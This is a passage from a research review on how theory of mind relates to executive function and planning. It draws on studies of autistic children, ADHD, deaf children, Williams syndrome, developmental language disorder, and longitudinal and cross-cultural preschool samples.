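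The published analysis adjusted for age, language, nonverbal intelligence and early mentalizing, while the abstract mentions no such adjustments and may have pooled the autistic and typical children. Predicting how much a child changes is also different from predicting the child's later score. The published analysis deserves more weight for these reasons, and it is the one that papers such as *Theory of Mind and Executive Function in Preschoolers with Typical Development* (Kimhi, Shoam-Kugelmas and colleagues, 2014) cite. Still, an effect that can reverse direction between two analyses of so few children is weak evidence for a fixed order. The published result also does not single out planning, because the executive tests covered flexibility and inhibition too.

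*The development of core cognitive skills in Autism* (Pellicano, 2010) also found that individual children's abilities changed considerably over the three years. As a group, the autistic children still did poorly on false beliefs, planning and set shifting, but far from all of them had this profile at either age. Older children may change less. *A longitudinal study of executive function and theory of mind development* (Ozonoff and McEvoy, 1994) followed autistic adolescents for three years and found serious deficits in both executive function and theory of mind, with little improvement in either. When neither ability changes much, it is impossible to see which one leads the other's development.

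Training studies could provide more direct evidence. Pellicano describes one in which Naomi Fisher and Francesca Happé trained some autistic children, about ten years old, in executive function and others in theory of mind. Two months later, the children trained in executive function had improved on mentalizing tests, but neither group had improved on executive tests. The gain in mentalizing therefore apparently didn't come from better executive function, which weakens the support the study would otherwise give Russell.

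### Other studies and another explanation

Two further studies link mentalizing in autistic children to executive function, though to different aspects of it. Kimhi and colleagues tested 29 autistic and 30 typical children aged three to six on the Tower of London, a planning task, and a test of flexible sorting. The children also had to predict what a person with a false belief would do in some stories and explain such a person's actions in others. Planning, flexibility and verbal IQ all helped account for scores on these false-belief tasks.

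Joseph and Tager-Flusberg (2004), in *The relationship of theory of mind and executive functions to symptom type*, gave false-belief tests, a tower test and several other executive tests to 31 autistic children with an average age of almost nine. According to Pellicano, mentalizing was related to performance on a game in which the child has to knock when the examiner taps and tap when the examiner knocks, after adjusting for verbal and nonverbal ability. Like the hand game, this game requires working memory and inhibition but no planning. Together, mentalizing and executive function helped to explain the severity of the children's communication difficulties, beyond the effect of language, but not their difficulties with social interaction or their repetitive behaviour.

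Some evidence suggests that planning and mentalizing are not linked. *Are Executive Dysfunctions Relevant for the Autism-Specific Cognitive Profile?* cites a twin study that found no association between them, and reports its own near-zero correlation between the two in autism. But that correlation compared average scores from different studies, so it shows only that studies whose participants planned better did not tend to have participants who mentalized better. Within each study, the better planners could still have been the better mentalizers.

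In *Can Executive Failure Explain the Social Symptoms of Autism?* (2008), Sarah White, Elisabeth Hill and Uta Frith found a pattern much like Pellicano's in a larger group. They compared 57 autistic children aged 7 to 12 with 27 typical children. About half the autistic children were severely impaired in mentalizing and about a third in executive function. The children tended to have both impairments, only a mentalizing impairment, or neither, though a few may have had only an executive impairment.

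White and colleagues accept that executive problems might come first, but they also suggest that poor mentalizing could cause mistakes on executive tests. Among the mistakes on these tests, they found many idiosyncratic or egocentric answers. An examiner never explains everything, so the child has to guess what kind of answer the examiner wants. A child with poor mentalizing may guess wrong and then carefully carry out the wrong task.

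This explanation would produce the same table. If poor mentalizing were the only reason autistic children failed executive tests, every child who failed them would also mentalize badly, while children with poor mentalizing who understood the instructions would pass. The empty row, for children who mentalize well but fail executive tests, therefore fits both Russell's view that mentalizing depends on executive function and the view that low executive scores are a side effect of poor mentalizing. Researchers could test between the two by spelling out exactly what the examiner wants and seeing whether the executive deficit disappears.

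The pattern may also change with age. Pellicano notes that Ozonoff and her colleagues never counted how many autistic people mentalized well but had poor executive function, though their percentages imply that there were at least ten. Of the 23 people in the group, 22 (96%) had an executive impairment and 12 (52%) had a first-order mentalizing impairment. That leaves 11 without a mentalizing impairment, and at most one of them had no executive impairment.

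By the lenient 1991 definition, then, at least ten of the 23 had the pattern that none of Pellicano's 30 children showed. Some of them may have been only slightly below average on the executive tests, and first-order stories are easy for many 12-year-olds. With second-order tests, the minimum falls to two. To reconcile the studies, Pellicano suggests that mentalizing is the main difficulty in early childhood and then catches up, while executive problems persist or become more obvious. If so, the one-way dissociation may apply only to young children.

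### The case against a mentalizing deficit

All these studies assume that false-belief tests reveal a real difficulty in autism. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) challenge that assumption in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory*, arguing that the evidence for a missing theory of mind in autism is weak and that the idea harms autistic people.

Many autistic people pass false-belief tests, and many children who are not autistic fail them, including children with language impairments, epilepsy, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. Gernsbacher and Yergeau think language explains much of this. They cite one study in which comprehension accounted for nearly half of the variation in false-belief scores and another in which vocabulary accounted for nearly three quarters.

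Several famous results have also failed to replicate. In 1986 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith asked children to put sets of four pictures in order. Autistic children did very well when the pictures showed a rock rolling down a hill, but badly when the story depended on what someone didn't know. In one such story, a boy takes a girl's teddy bear while she is turned away picking a flower, and she turns round in surprise. Autistic children scored 1.7 standard deviations below typical children on these stories. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found four replication attempts, in which the gap averaged only 0.04 standard deviations. For the Strange Stories, the gap was 1.7 in the original studies and 0.23 across more than a dozen replications.

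They also question whether the tests measure a single ability. Across 27 samples, scores on the Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes tests had an average correlation of just 0.09. In many large samples, mentalizing scores did not predict autistic traits, empathy or everyday social skills. They list 19 other studies in which autistic people were good at working out what others wanted or intended. They add that non-autistic people also have trouble understanding autistic people, so the difficulty is often mutual.

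Baron-Cohen has argued that every autistic person shows difficulty with mentalizing when the test suits their age and ability. Gernsbacher and Yergeau see this as a search for ever harder tests until one shows a deficit. Their objection has merit, because no result could count against the theory if every pass is taken to mean that the test was too easy.

Their criticism doesn't rule out more modest claims. The 2022 meta-analysis still found a gap of at least half a standard deviation in mentalizing, averaged over many studies. If the true gap is about that size, we would expect some failed replications, because a study with 20 people in each group would miss it about two times in three. Small samples don't explain the findings for the picture stories, where even the pooled result was almost zero. Language doesn't fully explain the mentalizing gap, because Pellicano's two groups had similar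 vocabularies and still differed on false beliefs. But a vocabulary test doesn't measure everything a child needs to follow a story, and grammar may matter more.

A person can also understand goals and intentions but have difficulty with beliefs. A child can see that Sally wants her ball without realising that she is wrong about where it is. If this pattern holds in autism, many autistic people may have difficulty with only part of mentalizing, much as B.M. understood first-order beliefs but missed sarcasm.

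### Passing by another route

Autistic children who pass false-belief tests may not always do so in the usual way. Happé found that only about half of autistic people with the verbal ability of a typical nine-year-old pass, a figure Joseph and Tager-Flusberg used to choose their sample. Typical children begin to pass at about four. Autistic children may learn the same skill late, or they may need much better language because they work out the answer from the wording.

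Training studies give some support to the second possibility. Joseph and Tager-Flusberg describe two in which autistic children improved on mentalizing tests but not in social competence or communication. The children may have learned how to answer the tests rather than how to read people. Other researchers have tried to keep participants from relying on deliberate reasoning by recording where they look as a story unfolds, but Gernsbacher and Yergeau point out that such measures have been difficult to replicate.

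Gernsbacher and Yergeau reject the idea that autistic people "hack out" the answers. They see no reason why autistic people, who have communication difficulties on average, would rely on language when non-autistic people do not. But the particular children who pass may differ from the average. The ten good mentalizers in Pellicano's study had a verbal IQ well above the population average, and she accepts that she cannot tell from her data whether they understood minds or had found another way to the answer.

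If some did compensate, they probably needed executive function to keep the story in mind and reason through it step by step. Children with poor executive function would then all have failed the mentalizing tests, even if executive function played no part in how mentalizing normally develops. The empty row would show how autistic children pass the tests, not the order in which children acquire the two abilities.

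Compensation is a smaller problem for the seven children who mentalized badly but did normally on the Tower of London. They failed several simple stories even though they answered the control questions correctly, but they could work out a series of moves in advance. Pellicano did not apply Crawford's stricter criteria, so some of these children may have had nearly equal scores on the two abilities. But they resemble B.M., and both meta-analyses imply that a great many autistic people plan normally. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that a child can learn to plan while having serious trouble understanding other people's beliefs. Autism research has not settled whether a child can learn to mentalize while planning badly.

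## ADHD, deafness and other developmental conditions

None of the 30 autistic children in Pellicano's study mentalized well and planned badly. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) seem more likely to show that pattern. They are inattentive, impulsive or restless enough to disrupt daily life, and as a group they do badly on many tests of executive function. If children need good executive function to learn to mentalize, children with ADHD should have trouble mentalizing too.

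### ADHD: weak control, but not clearly weak planning

In *Executive control and higher‐order theory of mind in children at risk*, Perner, Kain and Barchfeld (2002) had nursery teachers assess 234 children aged four and a half to six and a half. Twenty-one met slightly lenient criteria for ADHD. These children did worse than others their age on several executive tests, but no worse on advanced mentalizing tests, including second-order false belief. In the comparison group, children with better executive function tended to be better at mentalizing, as earlier studies had found with younger children.

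Perner and colleagues conclude that later progress in mentalizing does not come from better executive control. The finding is also consistent with Perner's view that executive function depends on theory of mind, since a child could have the necessary understanding and still lack control for some other reason. But the researchers selected the children using teachers' ratings rather than a diagnosis, so the children's executive problems may have been mild enough to leave them the control that mentalizing requires.

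Charman, Carroll and Sturge (2001), in *Theory of mind, executive function and social competence in boys with ADHD*, compared 22 boys diagnosed with ADHD to 22 typical boys. Again the two groups did equally well on an advanced mentalizing test, and the boys with ADHD did worse on a test of inhibition. But they did no worse on a planning test once the researchers adjusted for age and IQ. These boys therefore had weak inhibition and normal mentalizing, which is not the pattern missing from Pellicano's study.

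Both studies may also have been too small to detect a mentalizing deficit. Bora and Pantelis (2015), in *Meta-analysis of social cognition in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, pooled 44 studies and found that people with ADHD scored 0.43 standard deviations below healthy people on mentalizing, a smaller deficit than in autism. A study with 22 boys in each group would miss a gap of that size about seven times in ten. Haza, Gosling and colleagues (2024), in *Research Review*, drew on 142 studies of social cognition in children and adolescents and found a gap of 0.84 standard deviations, almost twice as large. Age may explain part of the difference, because Bora and Pantelis included adults, in whom they found no significant mentalizing deficit.

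The average child with ADHD therefore has some trouble with mentalizing, but many children with ADHD do not. Pellicano used a cutoff of one standard deviation below the typical average. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a gap of 0.84 standard deviations puts about 56% of children with ADHD above that cutoff, compared with 84% of typical children.

The children who mentalize well may not be the ones with the worst executive function. *Are there associations between Executive Functions and Theory of Mind* (Ferreira and Osório, 2025) pooled 15 studies and found correlations of 0.20 to 0.38 between executive function and mentalizing in people with ADHD, depending on the kind of executive function. Even at 0.38, about two thirds of the people in the bottom 16% on an executive test would be outside the bottom 16% on mentalizing. Measurement error would explain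 some of these cases, since unreliable tests lower correlations, but probably not all of them.

Children with ADHD probably have more trouble with harder theory-of-mind tests, though the evidence is mixed. *The Role of Empathy in ADHD Children* (2025) reviews a study in which 69 children with ADHD, aged 8 to 15, did worse than typical children on both first- and second-order false-belief tests. In another, 42 children with ADHD had trouble only with the second-order test. In a third, 17 children did worse on Sally-Anne, a first-order test, but not on the ice-cream van story, a second-order one. That is the opposite of what we'd expect if difficulty mattered, though with so few children it may be chance. *A Systematic Review on Social Cognition in ADHD* (2024) cites a study in which children understood simple needs and desires fairly well but did poorly when a story involved humour or hidden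 intentions. But the two early studies used advanced tests, so easy tests can't fully explain their results.

The same systematic review reports that adults with ADHD mostly have no such difficulties. *Impaired empathy but no theory of mind deficits* (Abdel‐Hamid, Niklewski and colleagues, 2019), one of the more detailed studies of adults, is less reassuring than its title suggests. It tested 30 adults with ADHD who had never been treated for it and 30 healthy people of similar age, IQ and education. Participants watched a 15-minute film about four people spending an evening together, pausing occasionally to answer questions about what the characters thought, felt or intended.

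| Test | Adults with ADHD | Healthy adults |
|---|---|---|
| Trail Making, part B (seconds) | 86.4 | 57.1 |
| Stroop, naming the ink colour (seconds) | 88.6 | 75.7 |
| Film questions (out of 45) | 32.2 | 34.4 |

The difference on the film questions was not statistically significant, hence the title, but it was 0.47 standard deviations, slightly more than the average gap in Bora and Pantelis's meta-analysis. The adults with ADHD who were slower on the Trail Making test tended to score lower on the film (a correlation of −0.42), although Abdel‐Hamid and colleagues suggest that any mentalizing problems in adult ADHD are independent of executive deficits. The ADHD group did not take a planning test.

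### Deaf children and late access to language

Deaf children of hearing parents show something closer to the opposite pattern. Their mentalizing develops late, but they usually have no other developmental problem. If nobody around them signs, they often struggle to learn spoken language and fall several years behind in language. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025), their understanding of false beliefs is delayed by a similar amount. Children with larger vocabularies, and those who understood sentences like "Sally thinks that the ball is in the basket", were better at understanding false beliefs.

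The false-belief tests in these studies used as little language as possible, so the children did not fail simply because they couldn't follow a story. The paper infers that children need language to develop an understanding of false beliefs. That seems right, but it leaves open whether grammar or conversation matters more, since a child with better grammar has probably also had more conversations. Dowker and Frye favour conversation, suggesting that deaf children of hearing parents may mentalize late because they have had little exposure to talk about what people think and feel.

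Growing up and watching other people does not seem to make up for a lack of access to language. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adult homesigners, who never had access to an established language and communicate with gestures of their own. They had watched people interact all their lives but had not developed an understanding of false beliefs.

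If deafness itself delayed mentalizing, deaf children whose parents sign should be late too, even though they have a language from birth. *The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents* (2019) notes that earlier studies found better mentalizing in people with early access to sign language, which points to experience as the cause of the delay. Studies of hearing children provide some indirect support. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite studies in which children with fewer siblings, or fewer adult relatives living nearby, were more likely to fail false-belief tests.

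Not all the evidence fits. Holmer, Heimann and Rudner (2016), in *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children*, tested 13 Swedish children in sign language. Their signing was normal for their age, but their mentalizing was delayed and was related to working memory rather than to signing. With 13 children, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link with signing. A child who signs well at school age may still have missed several years of early conversation.

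The 2019 paper also describes a study of 94 deaf university students, who scored lower than hearing students on sarcasm, second-order beliefs and double bluffs, even though their language was good enough for university. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025), which appears to discuss the same study, adds that the few students who had signed from birth did no better than the rest. This would count against the experience account if the study were sound. But the review points out that the researchers did not exclude students who got the control questions wrong, and that the test was probably written, which may have disadvantaged deaf students.

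Training studies test the role of experience more directly. In a study that Dowker and Frye summarise, Wu and colleagues trained 40 deaf college students in theory of mind, while 40 others had conversations about physical events. The students trained in theory of mind ended up with higher mentalizing scores. Like the autistic children who improved on tests but not in social life, they may partly have learned how to answer the questions. Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* that earlier diagnosis and better hearing devices may have changed the findings since the first studies, which would also fit an explanation based on experience.

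Research on deaf children's mentalizing has concentrated on language, and Holmer and colleagues measured working memory but not planning. Children who have missed years of conversation might plan as well as hearing children, or might have fallen behind in planning for the same reason. Until researchers test both abilities in the same deaf children, their late mentalizing is not enough to show that mentalizing and planning are separable.

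### Williams syndrome: fluent language is not enough

If missing language delays mentalizing, fluent language might protect it. Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, seemed at first to confirm this. People with it are typically very sociable, talk fluently and are good with faces, although many have an intellectual disability. Early researchers concluded that their mentalizing was spared, and some proposed that the mind has a separate social module.

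Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan tested this claim with a better comparison. They gave false-belief tests to children with Williams syndrome and to two other groups of the same age, IQ and language ability, according to *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* (2012). One group had Prader–Willi syndrome, another genetic condition, and the other had an intellectual disability with no specific diagnosis. *Overview of Social Cognitive Dysfunctions in Rare Developmental Syndromes With Psychiatric Phenotype* (2018) reports that the three groups perform at a similar level on standard tests. Children with Williams syndrome therefore do about as well as their language and general ability would predict.

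Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan proposed that Williams syndrome spares the reading of faces, gestures and tone of voice but not reasoning about beliefs. That would explain how someone can be so good with people and still fail the Sally-Anne test. Non-verbal tests have not supported the original claim. In one by Porter and colleagues, described in *Pragmatic skills in people with Williams syndrome* (2024), people with the syndrome scored below the level expected for their mental age. In a picture-sequencing task described in the 2018 overview, they had trouble with false beliefs but understood intentions, social routines and physical causes.

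According to the overview, such results mean that language does not influence mentalizing scores in Williams syndrome. Porter's result suggests almost the reverse, because people who do worse when they cannot use words may have been relying on words in the spoken tests.

The format of the test matters too. Hsu and Rao (2023), in *Computerized False Belief Tasks Impact Mentalizing Ability in People with Williams Syndrome*, replaced the usual flat pictures with animations and found that children with Williams syndrome understood false beliefs better. Some earlier failures may therefore have come from the pictures. Still, fluent speech does not guarantee an understanding of false beliefs.

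### Developmental language disorder

Children with developmental language disorder have severe and lasting problems with language that no hearing loss or known neurological condition explains. If language supported mentalizing and executive function equally, the disorder should impair both. In *The Interplay Between Language, Executive Functioning, Theory of Mind and Socio‐Emotional Functioning*, Arts, De Castro and colleagues (2025) tested this in 40 Dutch adolescents with the disorder and 36 typical adolescents at the same level of schooling.

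| Average score | Language disorder | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 81.7 | 94.8 |
| Mentalizing (out of 72) | 46.1 | 54.9 |
| Recognizing emotions (out of 96) | 52.1 | 53.6 |
| Visual working memory | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| Card sorting | 88.4 | 94.0 |

The mentalizing gap was about one and a half standard deviations, larger than the average gap in ADHD or autism. The groups did not differ in working memory. The card-sorting gap was about half a standard deviation and narrowly missed significance, so the result does not show that set shifting is intact.

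For the mentalizing test, the adolescents watched 12 short clips in which two young people joked, lied or were sarcastic. After each clip, they had to describe what had happened, explain it and say how they would respond. Smit and colleagues had designed the test for adolescents with language problems, but it still requires 36 answers in the person's own words. Some of the gap must reflect difficulty in explaining rather than in understanding. The groups hardly differed on the emotion test, which required no explanations, but recognizing a frightened face is also a different ability from detecting a lie.

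Vocabulary correlated 0.46 with mentalizing and only 0.23 with card sorting. Arts and colleagues calculated these correlations for both groups together, so the 0.46 partly reflects the lower scores of adolescents with the disorder on both vocabulary and mentalizing. Mentalizing correlated weakly with working memory (0.21) and card sorting (0.19), and neither correlation was significant.

Their executive function may be worse than this study's tests suggest. Meta-analyses of younger children with the disorder have found problems with inhibition, flexibility and visual working memory. The deficit in verbal working memory, which this study did not test, seems to be two or three times as large as the visual one. The study's visual working memory and card-sorting tasks also don't measure how well a teenager plans everyday activities. In an earlier study of 21 adolescents with the disorder, 75%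 of parents rated their child's executive function as clinically impaired, compared with 10% of parents of typical adolescents.

### How much language and general ability explain

Low general ability cannot explain the mentalizing gap in language disorder, because the diagnosis requires normal non-verbal intelligence. It may explain part of the gap in ADHD. Bora and Pantelis found that general cognitive impairment contributed to the social deficits, but Haza and colleagues found gaps of similar size using results adjusted for other factors. In Williams syndrome, language and general ability together seem to largely explain scores on standard false-belief tests.

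The evidence that language matters is stronger, at least for mentalizing. Deaf children with little access to language and adolescents who have trouble learning it both mentalize poorly. The effect of language on planning is unknown in all these groups. *The Role of Executive Functions in Social Cognition among Children* (2016), a study of Down syndrome, reports that earlier research linked false-belief understanding to flexibility, inhibition and working memory, but not to planning. Pellicano, however, did find a link to planning in typically developing children.

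Development seems to produce both mismatches between mentalizing and executive control. Some children with ADHD mentalize well despite weak inhibition, while many adolescents with language disorder mentalize poorly but have normal visual working memory. These findings compare group averages on different tests, and Karmiloff-Smith's objection applies to all of them, because a child can reach a normal score through unusual cognitive processes. For planning, the evidence still shows only one of the two mismatches. The boys with ADHD are the closest candidates for good mentalizing with poor planning, but their planning was normal after adjustment for age and IQ.

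## Whether one ability comes first in childhood

Typical children learn both to plan and to mentalize, so they seldom show dissociations as stark as those of B.M. and G.T. But one ability may still develop before the other, which researchers can look for by testing the same children at several ages. Only a few of these studies measure planning.

### Four accounts of the link

Preschoolers who do well on executive tests also tend to pass false-belief tests. According to the emergence account, this is because children need executive function to acquire the idea of a belief. Russell held this view, and so do the psychologists Moses and Carlson. *Korean Preschoolers’ Advanced Inhibitory Control and Its Relation to Other Executive Skills* (Oh and Lewis, 2008) summarizes their argument that children have to be able to reflect on their own thinking and resist an obvious but irrelevant response before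 they can appreciate different perspectives.

On the expression account, children need executive function only to show what they already understand. A three-year-old might know what Sally believes and still be unable to resist pointing to where the ball really is.

Perner argues the reverse, that children learn to control their own actions by understanding how mental states lead to behaviour. B.M.'s case challenges this view but does not refute it.

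Frye and Zelazo argue that both kinds of test require rules nested inside other rules. In the children's version of card sorting, the child sorts pictures first by colour and then by shape, using rules such as "if we are playing the colour game, then if the card is blue, it goes in this box." A false-belief question can have the same structure, as in "if the question is about Sally, then if she wants the ball, she will look in the basket." Perner objects that a child could do just as well with two separate rules, one for where to look themselves and another for where Sally will look.

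*Theory of Mind in Middle Childhood* (Devine, White and colleagues, 2016) sets out what the first three accounts predict when researchers test children more than once. The last row of the table follows from the idea that both tests draw on a single ability.

| Account | Does early executive function predict later mentalizing? | Does early mentalizing predict later executive function? |
|---|---|---|
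| Emergence | Yes | No |
| Expression | No | No |
| Perner's | No | Yes |
| Embedded rules | Neither should lead | Neither should lead |

### Whether the tests themselves create the link

Carlson and Moses (2001), in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control and Children's Theory of Mind*, gave 107 three- and four-year-olds several tests of inhibition and several of mentalizing. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.66, and the link remained significant after adjusting for age, sex, verbal ability and family size, among other factors. Most studies find a weaker link. Devine and Hughes (2014), in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found an average correlation of 0.38, so executive function accounts for about 14% of the variation in false-belief scores.

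If the expression account were the whole explanation, the correlation should shrink on a false-belief test that requires less inhibition. Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, tried one with 56 children aged three to six. In the story, identical twins put their ball in a box. One twin leaves, and the other plays with the ball and puts it in a different box. Later, one twin goes to the right box and the other to the wrong one. The examiner asks whether the mistaken twin looked there because he had stayed and played with the ball or because he had left the room. The child has already seen the twin go to the wrong box, so the child doesn't have to resist predicting that he will go to the right one.

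Card sorting correlated 0.65 with both this test and the ordinary kind, and a second study of 73 children gave the same basic result. Older children do better on all these tests, so age must account for part of both correlations. The twin test also offers only two answers, so a child can get it right by guessing. Still, the link was not noticeably weaker when the test did not require inhibition.

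The expression account also implies that three-year-olds should pass if the test is simple enough. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development*, found that children still improved with age on simpler versions. Across countries and many variations of the test, preschoolers went from worse than chance to better than chance, which suggests a real change in how they understand beliefs.

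Children nevertheless do better on false-belief tests that require less inhibition. Devine, White and colleagues also report that the correlation in the meta-analysis was weaker for tests that record where children look than for those that require an answer. Devine and Hughes therefore favour combining the two accounts, so that executive function helps children both to learn about beliefs and to show what they have learned.

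### Planning compared with inhibition

These correlations don't establish whether planning is also linked to mentalizing. Carlson, Moses and Claxton (2004), in *Individual differences in executive functioning and theory of mind*, tested this directly with 49 three- and four-year-olds. The children took a false-belief test and an appearance–reality test, which uses objects such as a sponge that looks like a rock. They also took a vocabulary test, three tests of inhibition and three of planning.

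One inhibition test was Bear/Dragon, in which children must do what a nice bear tells them and ignore a nasty dragon. The planning tests were the Tower of Hanoi, Kitten Delivery and Truck Loading. In the usual version of Truck Loading, the child delivers coloured party invitations to houses of matching colours. To deliver them efficiently, the child has to load them in reverse order, starting with the invitation for the last house.

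Bear/Dragon and a whispering test predicted mentalizing even after the researchers accounted for age, vocabulary and planning. Planning scores did not help predict mentalizing beyond what the other measures already predicted. Planning and mentalizing could still have been correlated before this adjustment, for instance because children with good inhibition did better at both.

The third inhibition test, in which children had to wait for a gift, did not predict mentalizing. This may be because waiting only requires a child to hold back, while tests like Bear/Dragon also require the child to keep a rule in mind and act on it, a distinction Oh and Lewis describe. Working memory may therefore be part of the link between inhibition and mentalizing.

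This is the most direct evidence against a strong link between planning and mentalizing in young children, but the sample was too small to rule out a weak one. With 49 children and these adjustments, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about three times in four, and one of 0.3 almost half the time.

Later studies do not settle the matter. Pellicano found a link between mentalizing and performance on the Tower of London in typical children, but not between mentalizing and performance on the pencil mazes. The link may reflect inhibition, for which she did not adjust. Kimhi and colleagues also found a link with planning, but they studied autistic and typical children together. A convincing replication would give the same planning and inhibition tests to several hundred typical children.

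### Which ability predicts the other

In longitudinal studies of preschoolers, early executive function usually predicts later mentalizing, and the reverse is less common. Marcovitch, O'Brien and colleagues followed 226 children from age three to five in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Relation Between Executive Function and Theory of Mind* (2015). Executive function at three predicted mentalizing at four, and executive function at four predicted mentalizing at five. Mentalizing did not predict later executive function in either period. Devine and Hughes found the same asymmetry when they pooled longitudinal studies, although a few individual studies have found influence in both directions.

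The asymmetry is a problem for Perner's account, but it does not rule out the expression account as clearly as the table of predictions suggests. A child with good executive function at three will probably still have it at four, and so will find the tests at four easier. Early executive function would then predict later test scores even if it played no part in learning about beliefs. To rule this out, researchers also have to control for executive function at the later age.

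Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*, followed 203 German children, testing them at four, five and a half, and seven and a half. By the last round, 158 were still taking part. The mentalizing tests became harder as the children grew. They covered ignorance and first-order false beliefs at four, and second- and third-order beliefs and a double bluff in the last round. At each age, children with better executive function tended to mentalize somewhat better, with correlations of 0.32, 0.23 and 0.25.

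The researchers then used a cross-lagged model, which estimates how well one ability at an earlier age predicts another at a later age while allowing for the other links between the scores.

| Executive function at | Mentalizing at | Did it predict? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5½ | No |
| 5½ | 7½ | No |
| 4 | 7½ | Yes |

A model in which mentalizing predicted executive function fitted the data clearly worse. Osterhaus and colleagues conclude that executive function matters most when children are about to acquire a new idea, such as one person having a belief about another's belief. Oddly, though, executive function at four predicted mentalizing more than three years later but not at the age in between. The researchers point out that 88% of the children counted as competent mentalizers at five and a half, which left less variation to predict. That could explain the first nonsignificant result in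 the table but not the second. The final mentalizing scale was also short and had a reliability of only 0.47, so roughly half the variation in its scores was noise. Only one of the three paths was significant, so the study gives the emergence account modest support.

The same study sorted children into four paths:

| Path | Mentalizing over the three visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently high performers | Good at all three ages | 22% |
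| Late bloomers | Poor at four, good at both later ages | 38% |
| Partial achievers | Good at five and a half, but poor on the harder tests at seven and a half | 34% |
| Inconsistent performers | Varied in other ways | 6% |

The late bloomers and partial achievers had weaker language at age four than the consistently high performers, and the inconsistent performers had weaker inhibition at seven and a half. Osterhaus and colleagues take the partial achievers as evidence that harder mentalizing requires a new insight and not just more mental capacity. But limited capacity could also explain this group, because a child who can keep track of two people's beliefs but not three would follow the same path.

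Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025), in *Thinking about thinking*, looked more directly at which ability appears first. They tested 52 Scottish children three times over about a year, starting at age three or four. At the first visit, 52% passed the inhibition tests and 19% passed the mentalizing tests. No child passed the mentalizing tests without also passing the inhibition tests. If the two abilities had been unrelated at that first visit, about five of the roughly ten children who passed the mentalizing tests would be expected to fail the inhibition tests.

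Like the one-way dissociation Pellicano found in autistic children, this one may have appeared only because the mentalizing tests were harder. In the easiest of them, the child hears that Teddy thinks a cat is hiding in a tree and is asked where Teddy will look. At the first visit, 67% of the children passed this test, more than passed on inhibition. Passing it takes little understanding of false beliefs, but the result shows that the apparent order depends on which mentalizing test researchers choose.

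The study also tested whether children could judge how certain they were of their answers. Most could do this at the first visit, and those who did it well tended to have better inhibition later. So Perner may be partly right that some awareness of minds comes before self-control, if that awareness begins with one's own mind.

Training studies also test these accounts. *Individual differences in executive functioning predict preschoolers' improvement from theory-of-mind training* (Benson, Sabbagh and colleagues, 2013) describes training 24 children aged about three and a half who had done poorly on false-belief tests. Those with better executive function improved more, as the emergence account predicts, though they may also have been better at showing what they had learned. Kloo and Perner (described by Oh and Lewis) found that practice in card sorting improved false-belief scores and that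 practice with false beliefs improved card sorting. That result is easier to explain if each ability helps the other.

The evidence that executive function helps children acquire mentalizing is weaker after about age six. Devine, White and colleagues tested 137 British children at six and again at ten. The two abilities correlated at both ages, but neither predicted change in the other. The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. Osterhaus and colleagues cite a study in which working memory at nine predicted advanced mentalizing at ten, so executive function may still have some influence at that age.

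### Good executive function without early mentalizing

If executive function were all that children needed to mentalize, those with unusually good executive function should mentalize unusually early. Sabbagh and colleagues tested this in *The Development of Executive Functioning and Theory of Mind* (2006) by comparing 109 preschoolers in Beijing with 107 in the United States. The Beijing children did better on every executive test but were no better at mentalizing. Within each country, though, children with better executive function tended to mentalize better.

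These findings are compatible if executive function helps children learn about minds but something else also limits how fast they learn. A Beijing child with better self-control than their classmates may learn more from the same conversations and experiences. But if those experiences teach Beijing children less about beliefs, better self-control won't put the whole group ahead.

Oh and Lewis found an even larger mismatch in 40 South Korean children aged three and a half to four and a half. On the day/night test, children must say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. The Korean children were right 92% of the time, compared with about 70% for children of similar age in an earlier Western study. All but one passed card sorting, which three-year-olds usually fail. Yet fewer than 40% could say what someone who had not looked inside a chocolate box would expect to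 find there. In a second experiment, with 76 Korean and 64 British children, the Korean children showed a similar advantage in executive function, and the link between executive function and mentalizing was weaker among them than among the British children.

Nearly all the Korean children could follow the nested rules of card sorting, yet most failed the false-belief test, which is a problem for Frye and Zelazo's account. This also counts against the idea that poor inhibition is the only obstacle to passing. However, the Korean children were ahead of American children in only part of executive function. Their working memory was no better, so it could still have held them back. When nearly everyone gets top marks on a test, its scores cannot correlate strongly with anything, which may explain why the link looked weaker in Korea.

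Parents may account for some of the difference in theory of mind. Hughes, Devine and Wang (2017), in *Does Parental Mind‐Mindedness Account for Cross‐Cultural Differences in Preschoolers’ Theory of Mind?*, studied 120 British and 121 Hong Kong preschoolers and their parents. The British children were better at mentalizing, and their parents were more mind-minded, meaning more inclined to think of their child as someone with thoughts and feelings. The difference between the parents accounted for the difference between the children. Parents might also become more mind-minded because their child talks more about thoughts, but the result fits the evidence from deaf children that conversation matters for theory of mind. Like the preschoolers, older Hong Kong children outperformed British children on executive tests, as Wang, Devine and colleagues found in *Theory of mind and executive function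 during middle childhood across cultures*.

Li and Leung (2024), in *The roles of language and executive function*, found that language also predicted false-belief scores, even after they controlled for executive function. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, inhibition affected false-belief scores directly at the first visit but mostly indirectly by the third. A recent study, *Emotional understanding in Japanese children 3–6 years*, found no significant link between executive function and mentalizing.

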